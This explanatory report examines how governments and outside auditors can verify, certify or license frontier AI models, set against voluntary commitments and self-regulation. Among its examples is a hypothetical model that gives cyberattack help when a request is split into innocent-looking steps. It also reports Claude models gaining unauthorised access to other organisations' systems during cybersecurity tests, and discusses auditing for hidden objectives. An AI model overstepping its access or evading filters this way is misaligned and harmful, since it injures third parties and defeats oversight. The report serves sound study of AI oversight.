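# Government verification and regulation of AI as a complement to private responsibility

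## What do verification, certification and licensing of AI mean?

Governments have begun to check AI systems and the companies that develop them. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, developed by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer of such a model knows far more than the customers, insurers and members of the public it affects, or anyone else outside the company, about how the training went, what the safety tests found and how well the finished model is guarded against theft. Publishing everything would not close this gap, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Regulation in this field is largely an attempt to have someone trustworthy examine the evidence, and to settle what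 happens when it shows problems.

People often use the terms in this debate loosely. "Licensing" can mean permission to release a model or government approval of the private firm that examines the model. Most of the terms are older than AI and grew out of the certification of manufactured goods. The reference definitions are in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two international bodies that write technical standards for industry.

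### The terms

Verification is checking, with evidence, whether a claim about an AI system or its developer is true or a stated requirement is met. ISO/IEC use the word only for claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained. They call checking a claim about future use validation, which confirms only that the claim is plausible. An outsider can therefore verify how much computation a company used to train a model, but not that the model will be safe in hospitals. Verification is also only as useful as the claim being checked. Brundage and colleagues observe that it achieves little if a company says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

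An audit is a broader, structured examination of a company's systems, records and practices against stated criteria. The criteria have to exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. An audit usually includes many single verifications, as well as considerable judgement about whether the company's practices are adequate.

Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a system or company has met the criteria. When the company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. A certificate gives assurance but "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

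Accreditation sits one level up. It is recognition that the certifier is itself competent and independent. ISO, in its advice on choosing a certifier, notes that accreditation is not compulsory, so a company can hold a certificate from a body that nobody has checked. (Several American states are setting up schemes to approve private verifiers of AI, known as independent verification organisations or IVOs, and there the government takes roughly the accreditor's role.)

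Licensing forbids an activity without prior permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) treated licensing as certification that is mandatory before release. That is accurate about the examination but understates the change, because a company that could otherwise release a model unless someone stopped it must instead wait for permission.

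ISO/IEC sort checkers into three groups by their interest in the result. The first party is the provider of the thing being examined, including its investors and any outside consultant who works under the company's control. The second party has a user's interest, and includes buyers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce product laws on the public's behalf. A third party is independent of both. Writers on AI often use "third party" more loosely, to mean anyone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, count pre-release testing by British and American government institutes as third-party assessment.

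### From a company's word to prior permission

Three questions tell the regimes apart: who checks, against what criteria, and what follows from failure.

| Regime | Who checks | Against what criteria | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | The developer | Criteria of the developer's choosing | Whatever management decides, unless a law makes the statement binding |
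| Voluntary certificate | An outside body that the developer engages | A published standard | No certificate, or loss of an existing one; the model can stay on sale |
| Mandatory audit | An outside auditor | Legal requirements, or the developer's own published commitments | An adverse report, on which regulators, courts or buyers may act |
| Prior permission | A public agency, with or without private verifiers | Conditions that the state sets | No lawful release |

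Suppose a fictional developer, Tarnbrook, has just finished training a frontier model called Tarn 2. Tarnbrook has published a safety framework, which states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. In it, Tarnbrook promises not to sell a model if an ordinary user can get serious help with a cyberattack from it. Tarn 2 refuses direct requests for such help, but it complies when the user breaks the job into small, innocent-looking steps.

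If Tarnbrook's own word is the only assurance, safety depends on its testers, who may miss the flaw. If they find it, management can repair the model, postpone the release, or decide that a user who splits up a task so cleverly is not "ordinary". Outsiders see only the report that Tarnbrook chooses to write. A law can make this arrangement stricter without sending in an examiner. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813* (2026), state law already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Tarnbrook would still be judging its own model against its own criteria, but knowingly releasing the flawed model would now be illegal as well as a breach of its promise.

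Next, suppose Tarnbrook wants to sell to banks and seeks a voluntary certificate. Whether the certifier finds the flaw depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, a widely cited standard, covers an organisation's structures, processes and controls for managing AI, so a certifier could pass Tarnbrook without ever trying the split-up attack. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten instruments of AI governance, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found none that requires evidence that a system actually benefits the people it serves. If the standard did include hostile testing, the certifier might find the flaw and would then refuse the certificate. Tarnbrook would lose the banks' business but could still sell to everyone else.

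Losing the banks as customers might hurt a great deal, though. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect their customers' data, is legally voluntary, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how it became effectively compulsory once large corporate buyers refused to deal with suppliers who lacked it. California's new verification law depends on similar commercial pressure because, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, it doesn't require any developer to engage a verifier.

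Under a mandatory audit, Tarnbrook cannot decline the examination. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit concerned with catastrophic risk, which broadly means mass death or very large economic damage. A yearly audit may come months after Tarn 2 goes on sale, which is why Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews whenever a company releases a major model or suffers a serious incident. The auditor finds the flaw and reports that Tarnbrook has not kept to its framework. However, a legislature can require a company to undergo an audit without requiring it to pass. If the statute requires only the audit, Tarnbrook has complied once the report is complete, however bad the findings. A regulator can order a repair or levy a fine only if some rule gives it that power.

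It helps to separate examining AI from deciding how to act on the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers define which risks call for an examination, standards bodies write the criteria, and verifiers apply them. The verifiers' findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about them.

Under a rule of prior permission, Tarnbrook must get an agency's approval before it releases Tarn 2. It applies, the examiners find the flaw, and the agency refuses because of it. Tarnbrook repairs the model and applies again, earning nothing from it in the meantime. Releasing Tarn 2 without permission would have been illegal even if the model had turned out to be harmless. Such a strict rule has drawbacks. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system, and noted the concern that licensing would protect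 established companies against newcomers.

Some proposals fall between an audit and a licence. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for compulsory testing of frontier models and said the release of those that fell short should be "blocked or reversed", in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A power to reverse a release is not licensing, because the company can release the model without permission and the government has to act, and presumably give reasons, to have it withdrawn. A power to block a release is closer to licensing, but it is licensing in the strict sense only if the company has to wait for the government's decision before releasing the model.

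### What the examiner examines

The checks described so far examine Tarn 2 itself. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish four things that can be verified: the model before release, a product built on it, a deployment in a particular setting, and the system once people are using it. The results can differ between them. Tarnbrook's own chat product might run Tarn 2 behind a filter that catches the split-up attack, so the product could pass a check that the bare model fails. A recruitment firm might then use Tarn 2 to rank job applicants. The firm would have little concern about cyberattacks but would need to know whether the ranking is fair, which no test of the bare model will show. If the same firm used Tarn 2 only to draft emails, an outside examination might not be worth the trouble.

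A finding therefore holds only for one version, in one setting, for one use. Tarnbrook cannot apply a favourable result for Tarn 2 to Tarn 3, and in Kalkar and colleagues' view, it would not be able to apply that result to a new group of users either.

Checks can also cover the developer's organisation. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who looks only at models will miss much of the danger, since risk also comes from a company's computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They call mistaking one part for the whole an "abstraction error". A model can do harm even if it is never sold. Tarnbrook's engineers, for example, may already be using Tarn 2 inside the company, and a thief may copy it.

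This seems to conflict with the view of Kalkar and colleagues, who do not want findings applied to a developer in general, but the disagreement is mostly about which claim the evidence has to support. An audit of the organisation can show that Tarnbrook guards its models well but not that Tarn 2 ranks applicants fairly, while an audit of Tarn 2 can show the second but not the first. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company further down the chain, such as the recruitment firm, is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model or system. The two camps do compete for money and political attention. Of the American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list, most that specify a level apply to the model, usually because of concern about catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues object that everyday harms will go unexamined as a result.

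### Who else is responsible

A government examiner, if there is one, joins a number of private parties who already have some hold over Tarnbrook.

Management has the most direct control because it sets the budget for safety work and the release date, and decides what outsiders may see. The board can replace management and insist on reading what the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues would give boards and executives the full audit report, and outsiders a summary or a redacted version. Investors control capital and its conditions, but they have difficulty judging what they are funding. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that better AI practices made a company more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

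Insurers control the price and terms of cover and can refuse it. Some already exclude harms from AI altogether. Customers decide whether to buy, and after that they control things that Tarnbrook does not. The recruitment firm chooses which applicants Tarn 2 will rank and whether a person looks at the ranking before anyone gets a rejection. It also holds the complaints, which may be the best evidence of how the system behaves in use.

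These parties can bargain with Tarnbrook but cannot bind its competitors. A bank that insists on a certificate protects itself, but a less careful rival of Tarnbrook still sells to less careful customers. Brundage and colleagues see a risk that responsible developers alone will bear the costs of auditing while the public remains exposed to the weakest companies. Only a public authority can impose requirements on a whole industry.

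### What "complement" means

A public check complements private responsibility when it adds to what private parties must do without changing their existing duties. If the agency clears the repaired Tarn 2, Tarnbrook's management must still watch for new faults, its board must still supervise, and the recruitment firm must still look at its rankings. A court can still find any of them negligent.

Government clearance would replace private responsibility if it legally discharged those duties. An earlier version of California's bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), took a halfway position. It would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The developer would still have had a duty of care, but the burden of proof would have shifted to the injured person, who could have won by showing that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

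Endorsement is different again, because the state vouches for the product. California's legislators were wary of this. The June 2026 text of the bill called for a prominent notice that publishing a standard did not mean recommending any AI system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection report. A customer who mistakes a pass for a recommendation has less reason to check the product himself.

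Companies' legal duties may weaken in practice even if they remain in law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that companies may do what a regulation requires and then stop. Brundage and colleagues expect outside audits to strengthen private checks. A company that expects an independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier, and insurers get the verified information they need to price its risks. Both arguments are about incentives, and both could be right about the same company. For example, Tarnbrook might drop tests that no auditor reads while taking more care over those its insurer reads.

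## How far can AI companies be relied on to regulate themselves?

In the first years of the frontier AI industry, companies largely wrote their own safety rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. Under self-regulation, companies set, apply and check the rules themselves, alone or as an industry. How much a government needs to add depends on how well self-regulation works.

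### Knowledge, speed and reputation

A developer knows its own model better than outsiders do. This is a reason for outside checks, but it also favours self-regulation, because the company can act immediately on what it knows. Tarnbrook's testers have worked with Tarn 2 for months and can try a repair on the afternoon they find a fault, while a legislature may need a year to agree on what counts as a fault.

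Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stronger safeguards once a model might seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that commitment, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the new safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to do this work, and reports that some competitors then built similar classifiers.

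Reputation is supposed to motivate AI companies to regulate themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice obliges others to copy it. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The only evidence for this is his own recollection, and he has good reason to think well of the strategy. Still, the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about.

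### Why a careful company may still release too early

A company that skimps on safety keeps the savings, while much of the resulting harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. Competition makes this worse. Suppose Tarnbrook has a rival, Oxmere, whose new model has the same flaw as Tarn 2. Each company can release its model at once or spend three months on repairs. The table shows invented profits for each company and the expected loss to everyone else, in the same units.

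| | Oxmere repairs first | Oxmere releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarnbrook repairs first** | Tarnbrook 6, Oxmere 6; outsiders lose 1 | Tarnbrook 2, Oxmere 8; outsiders lose 6 |
| **Tarnbrook releases now** | Tarnbrook 8, Oxmere 2; outsiders lose 6 | Tarnbrook 4, Oxmere 4; outsiders lose 10 |

Two hypothetical AI companies, Oxmere and Tarnbrook, can each release a model now or wait and repair it first. If Oxmere waits, Tarnbrook earns 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If Oxmere releases, Tarnbrook earns 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Tarnbrook earns 2 more by releasing in either case, and Oxmere faces the same figures. Both therefore release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

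A penalty of more than 2 for early release would make waiting the better choice for Tarnbrook, whatever Oxmere did. With a penalty of 3, Tarnbrook would earn 5 by releasing and 6 by waiting if Oxmere waits, and 1 by releasing and 2 by waiting if Oxmere doesn't. A reward for waiting would have the same effect if customers and recruits favoured the careful company enough to add 3 to its profits. Amodei in effect argues that this reward is often large enough. Its size probably varies from one safeguard to another. A bank will pay extra for a model that keeps the bank's data secret, but it has little reason to pay for protecting strangers from a weapon that another customer might build.

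Tarnbrook and Oxmere could also agree to wait, since both would gain. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, so each would need a way to see what the other was doing. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has likewise argued that a possible pause in AI development would require all the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Verification would therefore be useful to the companies even if no government ever punished anyone.

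An agreement between companies would still leave out the people it is meant to protect. Suppose another month of repairs would spare outsiders their remaining loss of one unit and cost each company a quarter of a unit. Society as a whole would gain from the extra month, but two companies that cared only about profit would both skip it, even if they trusted each other completely.

### The White House commitments of 2023

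In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included letting internal and external testers attack their models, protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The companies stated in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

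Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator that its publications showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed in about three quarters of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

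The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The other ten companies averaged 41%, with Apple the lowest at 13%.

The companies scored best on promises that also help sales, which is roughly the pattern the competition argument predicts. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, which is inconsistent with its individual scores.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

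However, a score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards against theft. Some of the high scores are also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The study also does not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Those that signed first scored highest, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because their business practices fitted the commitments better.

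So the study is better evidence of how accountable the companies were than of how they behaved. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the sixteen companies had promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House had created no way to monitor them or inform the public about them.

### Anthropic drops one promise and delays a model

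Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a much more demanding promise. The company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, having never had to pause under it.

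Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited its finding that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and its view that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without government help.

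The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards and lists stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits the company to delay a very capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk but it has not yet matched them. In terms of the table, Tarnbrook would promise to wait if Oxmere were far behind or known to be careful, but would promise nothing for the case in which Oxmere releases now, which matters most in a race.

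Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to the change. They point out that the old promise already had an escape clause, in a footnote, in case competitors were less careful. They also think the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold from the public.

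A company has an interest in blaming its competitors when it breaks a promise, but the episode still supports the case against relying on self-regulation. A developer that had built its reputation on safety concluded that it could not sustain an unconditional promise. No outsider had to approve the change, and Anthropic was not fined. It did lose some trust, since many people had taken the old commitment to be binding. By 26 May, the company had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions.

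Nine months later, the same company did slow down. Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the announcement. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

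In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated a much smaller effect. In the group's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The company's staff can keep improving their methods while one training run is stopped, and so recover most of the lost time.

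Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. Six weeks may be long enough to fix a weakness in security, which was the stated purpose, and a forecast of capabilities leaves out that benefit. But if the aim is to give society more time to prepare, the delay achieved very little. Judging by Lifland's figures, a different kind of restraint would do more. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Lifland estimated that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

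Like Anthropic, OpenAI has held back. It paused its training after a security breach in the summer of 2026, according to Axios. So companies can restrain themselves despite competition, at least when the restraint is brief or follows a scare. But nobody else can count on them to do so. Commenting on earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

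### The accord of September 2026

A more collective attempt came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

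*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

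The text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

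This improves on 2023 in one respect, because anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, whereas "advancing AI safety research" could mean almost anything. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The company also hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

If Tarnbrook had signed, its auditor might find the split-up attack and report it to the board committee, which would be expected to have the model repaired. If the committee did nothing, Tarnbrook would have broken its commitment, but the accord provides no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

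The threat of legislation can discipline an industry even if no law follows. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. But the threat was weak from the beginning. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails".

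### Chemical companies without a penalty

Other industries have made similar promises for long enough that researchers can measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies worldwide. The main American chemical trade association responded at the end of the 1980s by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the early years the association neither required outside inspection nor expelled companies that ignored the codes.

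Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal register in which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant given its size and line of business, then measured how far each of several thousand plants was above or below that level from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates they improved more slowly.

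King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work. But companies chose whether to join, and those that did tended to pollute more to begin with, which weakens the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

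The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while fumes mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, self-regulation can work well without penalties where the company would bear much of the harm. AI developers would then need less supervision over faults that annoy paying customers than over misuse that injures strangers.

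Researchers could discover this only because the law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme. Wang and colleagues had no such register for AI, so they had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each site roughly every two years and give it a confidential grade. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, describes how INPO's president went through the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, which embarrassed the heads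 of badly run plants in front of their peers. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

INPO worked alongside a public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO's peer pressure did little at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the Commission used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly condemned the company's management to its board, and the top executives soon left.

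Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. The Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, and since every operator had joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. Neither case isolates the effect of a public sanction. Still, the two cases and Anthropic's own account of why it dropped its promise make it reasonable to expect that private checks on AI will be most reliable when a government can act against a company that ignores them.

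### Why AI is a harder case

INPO had advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. In its early decades most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling in its 2011 report, but noted that oil companies, unlike those nuclear operators, competed with each other and guarded their technology. AI developers do the same. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a good deal about a competitor's technology as well as its safety practices.

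Nuclear operators also knew that a disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees meant by his title. Trump's remark about companies policing each other assumes that AI companies are in a similar position. That may be partly true, since a catastrophe would probably bring strict laws for everyone. But after a smaller failure, a rival may gain the failed company's customers instead of suffering with it.

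The safety of AI development is also hard to measure. A regulator can measure a chemical plant's emissions every year and fine the company if they rise. AI catastrophes would be rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence that a developer was careful, and a fine afterwards would come too late for the victims. Public sanctions would have to apply earlier, to things such as missing safeguards, false reports or refusing entry to inspectors. Anthropic's trouble with its own danger thresholds suggests that even an honest and well-informed examiner will sometimes be unable to tell whether a model is safe enough.

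## What can an outside examiner verify about a frontier model and its developer?

An outside examiner can establish fairly reliably what a developer has done and how its model behaved in specific tests. It is much harder to show that the model will not cause serious harm once millions of people use it, which is usually what the public wants to know.

### The steps of an examination

Suppose Tarnbrook engages an examiner before it releases Tarn 2. They first need a claim precise enough for evidence to refute. Tarnbrook's promise is too vague, because people can disagree about which users are "ordinary" and what help is "serious". The examiner might instead propose testing the claim that a person with no security training, given the chat product for a day, cannot obtain working code for breaking into any system on an agreed list.

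The examiner also has to decide what counts as Tarn 2, because a finding holds only for one version and use. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the examination record to state the model's version, the tools and data connected to it, its permitted uses, the people who operate it and whatever the examiner left out.

The developer has more control than the examiner over access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models from outside evaluators and demanded results at very short notice. An examiner with only four days would probably run existing tests and might not think to split up the attack.

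Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the results of tests that the company picked. They also want protection against gaming, because if Tarnbrook knew the questions in advance, it could train Tarn 2 to refuse those and little else. The examiner should also test the model with its safeguards switched off. If the bare model cannot write working attack code, flaws in the filter hardly matter; otherwise, Tarnbrook's claim depends entirely on the filter.

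Tests cover only what the examiner observes, so the examiner also needs to inspect records. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone testing the public product during those eleven months could have found the classifiers working as intended.

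Having to hand records to an outside examiner can lead a developer to find a problem itself. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of a model's actions, for cases in which its Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. It reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the company noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing transcripts for an outsider.

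Interviews give an examiner information that the documents leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material but still sent more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. At Tarnbrook, the examiner might ask the testers whether anyone had overruled them.

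The examiner then reports the findings, including what the examination could not cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers cannot see the missing evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

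The examination has to be repeatable, because the model and the company keep changing. Brundage and colleagues want examiners to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those conditions fails. They propose automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of a model's public interface, alongside periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture.

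METR (2026) argued in a June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR had just tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside those companies.

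### What each kind of access can show

An examiner testing through the public interface sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. This is enough to prove a failure, since one successful split-up attack refutes Tarnbrook's claim, whatever else the company keeps secret. But if Tarn 2 refuses, the examiner cannot tell whether the model or the filter in front of it was responsible, or whether business customers get the same filter.

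Access to internals means access to the weights and to the computations the model performs as it answers. With this access, an examiner can briefly retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests, which helps show what it can do, or look for signs of something that its answers conceal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how much such access helps. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the training data contributed to the other teams' success, so the experiment does not show how much the weights alone helped.

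A third kind of access, to company records, covers training data, test results, security logs, monitoring alerts, accounts of how the company used its computers, and minutes of the meetings at which executives decided on a release. The examiner needs these records to find out whether Tarnbrook's management knew about the split-up attack. But the company produced them, so an examiner who reads a complete-looking set of logs still needs some reason to believe that nothing is missing.

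### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including researchers at universities, nonprofits and evaluation organisations, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. They do not grade the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could still find serious failings.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Tarnbrook's examiner would test Tarn 2, read the documents supplied and report that, if those documents are accurate, the model resisted the attacks the examiner tried. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.

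At AAL-2, the examiner sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. For example, they might check the logs to see whether the filter covered staff and contractors, instead of accepting an engineer's assurance that it did. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At Tarnbrook, they could test whether the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing them with independent measurements of the company's computers.

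At AAL-4, auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Tarnbrook's managers could not falsify the records or hide a dangerous model. Finding undeclared models is a separate detection problem. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they called for research and trials to make them feasible.

Higher levels require broader access, extending from the model to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read some material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. That might work, but someone would have to verify the summaries.

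### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the examiner makes *n* attempts to get attack code out of Tarn 2 and all of them fail. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The probability of a completely clean run is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, the examiner looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

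(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

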